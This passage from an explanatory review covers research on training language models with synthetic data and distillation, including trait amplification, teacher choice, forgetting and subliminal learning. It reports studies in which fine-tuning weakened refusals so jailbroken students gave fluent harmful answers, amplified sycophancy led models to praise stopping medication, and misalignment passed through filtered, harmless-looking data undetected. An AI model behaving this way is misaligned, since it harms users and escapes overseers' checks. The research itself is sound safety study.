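| Answers from several models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The synthetic answers in this table came from models in the same size class as the student. Students with several teachers also predicted human answers better than students with one did. Using several teachers therefore reduced the narrowing, but it still worked far less well than using human data.

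The design cannot show that diversity itself was responsible, because whenever there was a single teacher, it was a Llama model like the student. Learning from a single unfamiliar model might also make a student's outputs more varied. When the 70B student trained only on answers from the 8B Llama, its perplexity rose from 1.20 to 1.27, which supports this possibility.

Schaffelder and Gatt also tested safeguards, the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They confirmed earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals. They combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, and had a Llama model grade each response for harmfulness and quality. Students trained on human answers often complied, but with poor responses. Students trained on synthetic answers lost some of their safeguards but kept their fluency, so their harmful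 responses were more usable.

Using more teachers did not consistently raise or lower this danger. Among the 8B models' responses that scored at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality, 36% came from the student with a single teacher, compared with the 25% expected from an even split among the four versions. For the 70B student, replacing a small single teacher with a medium-sized one lowered the risk, but when there were several teachers, the risk rose with their size. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse, but they did not test this explanation. The same change in data can preserve variety while weakening a safeguard.

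### Whether traits grow over generations

A student that picks up a trait might pass on a stronger version to its own students. To test this, Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits:

- **Bliss:** a mystical, effusive tone
- **Lucky:** superstitious optimism
- **Hopelessness**
- **Sycophancy:** flattery and agreement
- **Misanthropy:** cynicism about human nature
- **Misalignment:** here, giving reckless financial advice
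- **Nvidia bear:** pessimism about Nvidia's stock

The seed model was an initial model fine-tuned on a few examples of a trait. In the main experiments, the seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on the answers. That copy then answered questions to train the next fresh copy, and so on, with only the text passing from one cycle to the next. Each trait was scored on 12 test questions, and a late rise of at least 15 points over the seed model counted as amplification.

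Most traits held steady or faded. Traits grew in a few runs, and whether they did depended on tiny changes in the amount of data. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew. With 26 seed examples, it dropped to nearly zero by cycle 6. Larger samples made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one test it lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

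Roe and colleagues also used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate model-written web pages entering pretraining. They tested bliss, misalignment and the Nvidia trait on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twelve of the 270 trials (4.4%) met the criterion: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. The criterion uses the best score from any late cycle, so one noisy measurement could satisfy it, and some of the 12 may not reflect sustained growth.

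The researchers reran the question-and-answer cases in which a trait had amplified and found the effect fragile. With the same seed model but new random sampling, the trait amplified again in 43 of 170 reruns (25%). When they also retrained the seed model, it amplified in only one of 170. This second figure exaggerates the fragility, because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. Hopelessness amplified in 36 of 60 reruns that kept the seed model, so its growth was more than an accident of sampling.

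### Preference training that continues from the last model

Growth was much more reliable under direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen one, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. Training lowers the loss

L = − log σ( b [ log (p_θ(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)) − log (p_θ(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

where p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model.

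After a first round of training on seed examples, Roe and colleagues took the chosen responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and also used it as the reference model. Across a wide range of settings, the lucky and bliss traits rose over the cycles, in some runs to the most extreme level. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles earlier.

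When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. To see why, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trait appears in 5% of responses (odds of 1 to 19) and one round of DPO triples the odds. If each round continues from the last model, six rounds multiply the odds by 3⁶ = 729, and the trait appears in 97% of responses. If each round restarts, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 19, and the trait stays at about 14%. Later rounds may have somewhat stronger examples to learn from, but each one still uses the initial model as its starting point and reference. Only one restarted configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, showed amplification, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

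Continuing from the last model is not enough by itself. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own documents without restarting it, they found no significant amplification. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards imitation, and a model that learns from its own samples already matches them. If it samples from its unmodified probabilities, the average push on its weights is

Σ p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0, summed over all responses y,

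because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only sampling error moves the model, and in no consistent direction. In DPO, the rejected responses come from an older model, so the push does not average out to zero, and it keeps pointing away from that model.

Restarting is therefore an effective remedy in these experiments, but it makes it harder for a developer to build on earlier rounds. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of consecutive DPO rounds and tracking traits that people often rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity. They think sycophancy could plausibly grow too, because users may consistently prefer agreement, but their DPO experiments did not include it.

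### Amplification and coherence

Models whose traits grew stronger often became less usable. In the ordinary fine-tuning runs, the lucky model scored near the maximum while producing little except luck-related emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or single tokens. Roe and colleagues describe this trade-off as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice such a model and users would abandon it.

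Loss of coherence is a weaker deterrent to amplification where it would matter most. Under continual DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. In the runs where the trait grew, the range of plausible next tokens grew too, so these models had not settled into one repeated answer. Models that became more sycophantic under ordinary fine-tuning also remained fluent. They praised people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, in repetitive but readable prose. A check for broken text could miss such amplification.

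### Verifying and selecting outputs

In the DPO experiments, the standard for selecting outputs changes with the model, because the newest response is always preferred. An independent checker can keep the standard fixed. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* reports that, in earlier experiments, models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data substantially outperformed models trained on unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, models trained on the full human-written dataset. These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing datasets and don't establish that a chain of models will stay stable over many generations.

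The distinction between early benefit and eventual outcome is central to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), whose subtitle names near-term improvements and long-term convergence. A toy case shows how the two can diverge. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, a model's estimate is −0.6, and the checker favours answers near 0.2. If selection moves the model halfway to the checker's value each round, the estimates are

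−0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.15, …

The error falls to zero in two rounds, then rises again and settles at 0.2. An imperfect checker can improve a poor model, then make it worse once it is good. A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would see only improvement.

Checkers that run code or compare answers with a key make only small errors on what they test, but they do not check other properties. A program can pass every test and still have a style or habit that the next model copies. Where no test exists, developers often use another model as the judge, and judges have preferences too. Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama models choose between pairs of summaries. The 8B model's average preference for its own summaries exceeded its preference for others by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama alone reduced the gap to 0.19, answers from several models reduced it to 0.16,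 and human answers eliminated it. A judge from the same family as the student may therefore favour the tendencies that a developer hopes to filter out.

Roe and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 in which fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, without an outside checker, improved their quality under certain conditions. One of the papers was on writing code. Training on synthetic text therefore does not always degrade a model, though a model can still decline when its training data is verified.

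### Small models and few generations

The small amount of training data is probably a bigger problem in extending these results to commercial models than the number of generations. A chain of 15, 20 or 50 rounds is already longer than most model families, and Llama, for example, had reached only its fourth version by 2025. But if the texts in Kovač and colleagues' chains averaged 100 tokens, each generation trained on 400,000 tokens, while the pretraining of Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion, about 15 million times as many.

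Small samples exaggerate drift from sampling error and reveal less about systematic mistakes. Traits grew briefly in tiny datasets and stayed stable in larger ones, which is consistent with this. Roe and colleagues saw diminishing returns from using 10 to 100 times more examples, but they caution that this may not hold at the scale of pretraining.

Nearly all these experiments also fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a lot of human text. Many started from such a model again in every generation, so each generation still benefited from human text even when its fine-tuning data was entirely synthetic. Models pretrained from scratch on their predecessors' outputs would lack this benefit and might decline more. But commercial developers mix in human data, filter their training text and can reject a bad model before release, which should slow the decline.

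In the ordinary fine-tuning runs by Roe and colleagues, trait amplification was fragile even in a model with 70 billion parameters. The conditions favoured growth, with strong seed examples, open-ended prompts and no human data in later cycles, so the low rate of amplification is meaningful evidence against accidental amplification through imitation. The continual DPO results come from a single model with 4 billion parameters. Traits grew in that model because training repeatedly pushed it away from an older model, a mechanism that does not depend on size. However, no one has tested how fast a large model would change, or whether its developer's other training would counteract the push.

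## Experiments on capabilities copied from a teacher model

In most of the chains described so far, the teacher was an earlier version of the student and had little to teach it. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is stronger than the student, and the developer wants the student's capabilities to change. How much the student gains depends on what the teacher's outputs contain and on whether the student copies the teacher's work or gets feedback on its own work.

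An answer gives the student only a result. Written reasoning adds the steps that led to it, and a trajectory adds actions and their consequences. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make a program work with a new release of a library. The agent runs the tests and traces a failure to a function that the new release lacks. It replaces the function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, writes a smaller fix and runs all the tests again. A student trained to reproduce the whole trajectory is trained on a reusable debugging procedure, but also on details of one program and incidental clutter.

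### Imitating a teacher's trajectories

Offline imitation applies the SFT loss to every step of a trajectory. Let hₜ be the history before step t, meaning the task and all earlier actions and results, and let the teacher's action aₜ consist of the tokens aₜ,₁, aₜ,₂ and so on. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(aₜ,ⱼ | hₜ, aₜ,₁, …, aₜ,ⱼ₋₁), summed over all trajectories, steps t and tokens j.

Tool results are part of the history, but developers normally leave them out of the sum because the student does not have to write them.

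Every history in this sum comes from the teacher. When the student works alone, it generates its own history, and a single mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited. Its training contains no example of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states the teacher visited. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) describes this as compounding error, since the student never trains on recovering from its own mistakes. The recovery in the library example is from a mistake the teacher made.

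If a student model never recovers from its mistakes, the number of steps it spends off track grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. It finishes a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and spends an average of 11 steps off track. In a 100-step task, it avoids mistakes 37% of the time and spends an average of 37 steps off track. If it could always get back on track within two steps, it would average only about one step off track in the shorter task and two in the longer one.

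### Feedback on the student's own trajectories

In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher scores each token the student writes. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, give the usual loss as

L(θ) = E [ KL( p_θ(· | h) ‖ p_T(· | h) ) ],

where the average E runs over histories h that the student produced, p_T is the teacher's probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. In the simplest version, the feedback on a token a is log p_T(a | h) − log p_θ(a | h). If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the feedback is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used on-policy distillation.

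The student now trains on text that follows from its own mistakes, but this helps only if the teacher gives good feedback on that text. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue texts in which a student had started to repeat itself, and the teacher kept repeating in 93% of cases. A teacher that would continue the repetition gives the repeated tokens a high probability, so its feedback can reinforce it.

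Zhao and Yu of NVIDIA argue that the teacher can often handle the states the student reaches, and that the problem is how it scores the student's output. They had a 9B teacher take over from an untrained 4B student at the points, from the fifth turn on, where the two disagreed most. The teacher then finished household tasks 44% of the time, compared with 40% for the student from the same states. In online shopping the figures were 10% and 6%, and in simulated science experiments 28% and 19%. The teacher scores each token without seeing how the episode ends, so it accepts another search or look around even when this uses up the student's turns. With a successful takeover in its context, the teacher lowered its scores for the student's hedging and searching words much more than for the student's other words.

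These numbers are consistent with more compounding error than Zhao and Yu suggest. The same teacher completed 63% of household tasks and 34% of shopping tasks when it worked from the beginning. Those were separate test tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the student's earlier moves probably left the teacher in a worse position.

Their remedy seems to work. They fine-tuned the teacher to give the better-informed scores without the takeover in its context, then used it for ordinary on-policy distillation. The 4B student's success rate on household tasks rose from 43% to 82% with the fine-tuned teacher, compared with 66% with the original teacher. The original teacher's own success rate was 63%, so a student can outperform its teacher, though each of these results comes from a single training run.

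### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that these student models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers at first rated about 70% of the students' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than their base models on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and some scores fell.

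The gap between style and knowledge was widest on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall:

| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Meanwhile, the share of the student's outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, matching ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. The students also became less toxic as they picked up ChatGPT's tendency to decline some requests, which is a trait rather than a capability.

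Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a capable student needs a better base model, because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. Their conversation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus. Imitation on a narrow task worked much better. With about 6,000 examples, the 13B student made up 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Capability can therefore rise or fall depending on how closely the training data matches the test, and raters who judge by tone will miss a decline.

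### What reasoning distillation changed

Since 2025, developers have often trained student models on long reasoning traces instead of short answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested what this adds by giving models up to 256 attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, a 7B maths model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek R1 went beyond what its base model could solve, while models trained with reinforcement learning did not.

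This result doesn't contradict the one from 2023, because a student can apply a method of reasoning to many new problems, while a fact about one film or footballer helps with only a few questions. The maths model was also already specialised in mathematics, so it may have had the knowledge the new methods required.

More recent work tries to improve the feedback. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) reports that spreading the teacher's guidance over several upcoming tokens raised average accuracy on reasoning tests to 52.2%, from 47.8% with standard on-policy distillation. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.3% on the 2024 problems and from 46.7% to 53.3% on the 2025 problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so these gains amount to one more problem solved for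 2024 and two more for 2025.

Comparing distillation methods only with each other can also hide an overall loss. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths solutions from an earlier study. Unlike the earlier researchers, they also tested the students before distillation. In most configurations, the students performed worse after distillation. The students had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and solve problems, and imitating another model's solutions may have disrupted what they had learned.

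### Four teachers and the same terminal tasks

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used agents that work through a computer's command line to test developers' common assumption that the strongest agent makes the best teacher. They turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks with automatic tests, and had four teacher models attempt them through the same simple agent program. They kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher, all on tasks that every teacher had solved, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B separately on each teacher's set. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark of command-line work.

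| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Training on any of the teachers raised the students' scores, which were only 2.5% and 3.4% beforehand. But students scored highest with the weakest teacher and lowest with the strongest. Each score is an average of three trials, and for the 32B student, the difference of about one point between GLM-5 and DeepSeek may be noise. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek is larger and appears at both student sizes.

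Yang and colleagues attribute it to how often the teachers checked their surroundings. Claude tended to solve a task in a few direct steps, while DeepSeek looked at files before changing them and confirmed the results afterwards. To measure this, they calculated the share of a teacher's actions that followed a look at the relevant file or folder:

targeted observation ratio = (actions with an earlier, relevant observation) / (all actions).

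The ratio was 2.5% for Claude, 13.4% for DeepSeek, and about 7% for each of the other two teachers. A student model that copies Claude's direct solution may lack the knowledge to solve a new task as directly, whereas checking first is useful on almost any task.

DeepSeek's trajectories are also nearly twice as long, so its students trained on more steps. Length alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because when DeepSeek had solved the same hard task several times, students learned slightly less from its longest solutions than from its shortest. Practice in recovering from errors doesn't explain the result either. DeepSeek remained the best teacher when the researchers used only tasks on which no teacher's trajectory contained an error message.

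The best evidence for the role of observation comes from training on the same DeepSeek trajectories with some steps left out of the loss. The student could still read these steps in its context but was not trained to produce them. Leaving out half the steps with relevant observations lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6% to about 17%, while leaving out the same number of steps with irrelevant observations lowered it only to 19.7%.

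Claude also became a better teacher when the researchers told it to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything. Its ratio rose to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. Claude's own success rate on the training tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%. Some of its weakness as a teacher therefore came from how it was prompted, and a different agent program might have changed the ranking.

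The students learned something even from failed trajectories. The 32B student reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failures, slightly higher than its score after training on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8B student reached only 3.5%, perhaps because a smaller model has more trouble separating a sound procedure from a wrong solution.

Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks, which is a possible confounder because it may have needed to look around less in the kind of environment it tends to generate. The choice of tasks matters as well as the choice of teacher. With DeepSeek as the teacher and 15,000 trajectories, the 32B student reached 24.3% on the researchers' own tasks, but 17% to 20% on equally large samples from an earlier collection.

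### Small students and strong teachers

A teacher can also be too far ahead of its student, a problem known as the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared long reasoning traces with short ones, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table gives the average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five maths tests:

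| Student size | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3B parameters learned better from short reasoning, and larger ones learned better from long reasoning. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker, since only the 0.5B student showed a clear difference. Mixing one part long reasoning with four parts short raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues suggest that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher, and a small model specialised in maths did have less trouble with long reasoning.

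Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the gap exists but doubt that it should decide the choice of teacher. They used Li and colleagues' data in their test of maths students, so many of the differences in the table are in how much a student lost. Li and colleagues had also kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes the strong teacher's extra correct solutions, including those to the hardest problems.

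Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where students had a lot to learn, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Where distillation helped and the teachers differed in size, signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of 11 tasks. Where the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, such signs appeared in two of ten. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mostly because they had more correct examples to learn from. These counts are approximate because most results come from single runs on small test sets.

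The same objection applies to the terminal study. Claude solved 88.7% of about 15,000 tasks, or roughly 13,000, but the comparison used only 8,100 of its solutions. The study shows that students learned less per task from Claude's trajectories. It doesn't show whether training on all of Claude's solutions would produce a worse student.

Test scores are also a poor guide to choosing a teacher in on-policy distillation. Two groups trained the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with different teachers, including one trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the GRPO teacher had the highest scores, but the student learned least from it. The group found that a good teacher gives higher probabilities to the student's correct attempts than to its wrong ones. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the GRPO teacher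 scored lower than the other teacher but produced the better student. That group found that the GRPO teacher's way of reasoning was closer to the student's.

A teacher model can improve a student without being able to solve the training problems itself. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers trained by the student's own recipe with teachers that had additional reinforcement learning. The teachers with additional reinforcement learning improved the student even when training used only problems they failed, while the others were ineffective even on problems they always solved. On-policy feedback therefore seems to convey something about how to proceed from one step to the next, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

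### Capabilities lost during distillation

Training on a teacher's outputs can weaken abilities the student already had, which researchers call forgetting. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced its accuracy from 46.8% to 41.0% on the kind of reasoning it was being trained for. The fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities and its reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The paper attributes this to the large difference between Gemini's outputs and the student's own, which forces large changes in the student's weights.

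Students forget less when they train on their own outputs. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and taught the new task at least as well. In further tests, they traced this advantage to its use of on-policy data, which the student generates itself during training. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher was the student itself with extra feedback in its context. SFT on this teacher's successful answers taught the student less about coding and caused more forgetting than on-policy training with the same teacher.

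*Surgical Post-Training* complicates this account because it found that SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused notable forgetting. One possible reason is that a fixed set of answers stops being on-policy as the weights change. The paper instead attributes the forgetting to the SFT loss, which keeps raising the probability of the given answers without limiting changes to the rest of the model.

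On-policy distillation risks narrowing the student's outputs. Suppose a teacher uses two methods equally often and a student uses the first 99% of the time. The on-policy loss, KL(student ‖ teacher), is 0.64, while KL(teacher ‖ student), which offline imitation in effect minimises, is 1.61. The on-policy loss is lower because the student rarely tries the second method and so gets little feedback on it. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this behaviour mode-seeking: the loss strongly penalises outputs the teacher is unlikely to produce, but barely penalises the student for leaving out some of what the teacher does.

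Outputs can also become narrower under the other loss, KL(teacher ‖ student). *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a small model that answers questions with a search tool, then applied reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, but the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts fell from 45.6% to 42.8%. The model became more reliable on some questions but stopped correctly answering others that it had sometimes got right. Reinforcement learning alone raised both numbers, so the distillation stage probably contributed to the decline, though Park and colleagues trained each version only once.

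Distillation could also harm calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A teacher's confident statement may rest on information the student lacks, and training on such statements teaches the student to guess confidently. Gudibande and colleagues cite this argument, and it is consistent with their finding that students sounded more authoritative while their factual scores fell. But they measured tone, not the students' stated or internal confidence, so this is only indirect evidence of worse calibration.

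### Two ways to keep errors out of training

One recent remedy, step rejection, removes a teacher's bad steps from an existing set of trajectories. Another, persistent teacher anchoring, corrects a student's bad steps as the student writes them.

Developers usually discard failed trajectories, which for hard tasks may mean discarding most of their data. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, kept them but gave each step a weight wₜ in the imitation loss:

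L(θ) = − Σ wₜ log p_θ(aₜ,ⱼ | hₜ, aₜ,₁, …, aₜ,ⱼ₋₁).

Claude 4 Sonnet judged each step, and harmful steps got a weight of 0 in the training loss while the rest got 1. Harmful steps stay in the history, so the student trains on the recovery but not on the mistake. The student, a 32B Qwen coding model, originally solved 7.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. It solved 28.5% after training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories, and 30.9% after training on the successes alone. When harmful steps in the failed trajectories were removed from the loss, it solved 32.2%.

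This last student had twice as many trajectories as the one trained on successes, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. In a cleaner test that used only failed trajectories, removing the harmful steps raised the score by 1.1 points. The judge found only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful. Applying it to the successful trajectories as well reduced the score to 29.4%, probably because it removed useful steps.

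In persistent teacher anchoring, a small student model proposes text in chunks. The teacher accepts each token that is among its own three most likely choices and replaces the first one that isn't with its top choice. The student then continues from there. Tool calls run only after the teacher has checked the whole turn, so a bad call cannot produce misleading results for the student to build on. Park and colleagues compared this method with ordinary on-policy distillation, following both with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

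| Remedy | Compared with | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rejection | Successful trajectories only | Software problems solved | 30.9% to 32.2% |
| Step rejection, failed trajectories only | The same trajectories with all steps | Software problems solved | 28.5% to 29.7% |
| Teacher anchoring, search tool | On-policy distillation | Solved at least once in four attempts | 32.1% to 34.6% |
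| Teacher anchoring, image zoom tool | On-policy distillation | Solved at least once in four attempts | 67.2% to 70.0% |

Teacher anchoring has larger gains than step rejection, but the tasks and measures differ too much to rank them directly. Teacher anchoring also beat reinforcement learning without distillation by only about 1.9 points on the same measure. The evidence for step rejection is stronger, because Slinko and colleagues repeated the training in their cleaner test and found a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8 points. Park and colleagues trained only once per setting, and only three of their seven differences in average accuracy were clearly larger than the noise from sampling answers.

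The most informative result came from the image tasks, before reinforcement learning. Corrections inside tool calls made up less than 1% of the tokens, but removing them lowered average accuracy on one test from 61% to 50%, below the 58% of ordinary on-policy distillation. A few wrong tokens in a tool call can therefore lower accuracy substantially, as the compounding-error account predicts.

Step rejection did not increase the range of problems the student could solve. The student solved 45.8% of problems at least once in seven attempts, the same share as after training on successes alone. Teacher anchoring raised the share solved at least once in four attempts, but it prevents the student from seeing the results of its own bad calls. Park and colleagues leave that experience to the later reinforcement learning and did not separately test how well the student recovers from a mistake.

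## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

In the distillation experiments so far, most of what a student learned, such as a debugging procedure or an authoritative tone, was visible in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

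### The owl experiment

The researchers take two copies of one model and give the first, the teacher, a trait, either through an instruction in its context (for example, that it loves owls) or by fine-tuning. The teacher then writes data on a narrow subject, such as continuations of number lists, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems. A filter discards anything that refers to the trait and, for the number lists, anything outside a strict format. The researchers fine-tune the second copy, the student, on what remains, without the instruction. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

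The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favourite animal or tree mentioned that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The comparison is needed because training on any list of numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

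The same method transmitted misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful answers. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences produced harmful outputs, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Another teacher was fine-tuned to write insecure code, training that tends to make a model's behaviour harmful in general. It wrote reasoning for maths problems, and the researchers kept only what was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

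Hints that the filter missed probably don't explain how the traits passed to the students. Cloud and colleagues searched for hints with prompted language models, by placing the data in a model's context, and by reading many examples themselves, but could not reliably detect the traits. These searches could have missed some hints. The stronger evidence is that the data usually had no effect on students built on a different base model, though a hint with an ordinary meaning should work on any capable model.

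### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. A version with squared error shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For some input x, let J be the matrix that records how fast each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

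δ = η Jᵀ J Δ.

The inner product of the two changes tells us whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless their outputs on x are the same. If Δ was a small gradient step that lowered the loss on some trait, the student's step lowers that loss too. The argument holds even if x is unrelated to the trait.

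For example, suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Training changes the teacher's weights to (1, 0). The trait is the output on the input (1, 0), which is now 1 for the teacher and still 0 for the student. The student then trains only on a different input, (1, 2), with the teacher's output of 1 as the target. One step of size 0.1 changes the student's weights to (0.1, 0.2), which raises its output on the trait input to 0.1.

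The same example would move a student that started at (0, 1) away from the teacher's trait. Its output on (1, 2) is 2, which is too high, so the step moves it to (−0.1, 0.8), and its output on the trait input falls from 0 to −0.1. Training on a second, different input could still give this student both of the teacher's weights. But in a network with billions of weights, many settings fit the same data, and most need not include the trait.

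The theorem does not specify the size of the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first of the many steps in fine-tuning, because later steps start from weights that the teacher never had.

Cloud and colleagues showed the effect over full training runs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher on digits also changes the extra outputs because all the outputs depend on the same earlier layers, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. This enables the student to classify digits without having seen a digit or a label. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates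 Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) ran this experiment with 100 random seeds and attributes the transfer to alignment with the teacher that lasted beyond the first training step.

### Students built on a different base model

The theorem doesn't predict transfer between models with different weights, but doesn't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues mostly found none. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on animal preferences to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, and transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could influence each other. The researchers think OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, in which case the exception supports the theorem.

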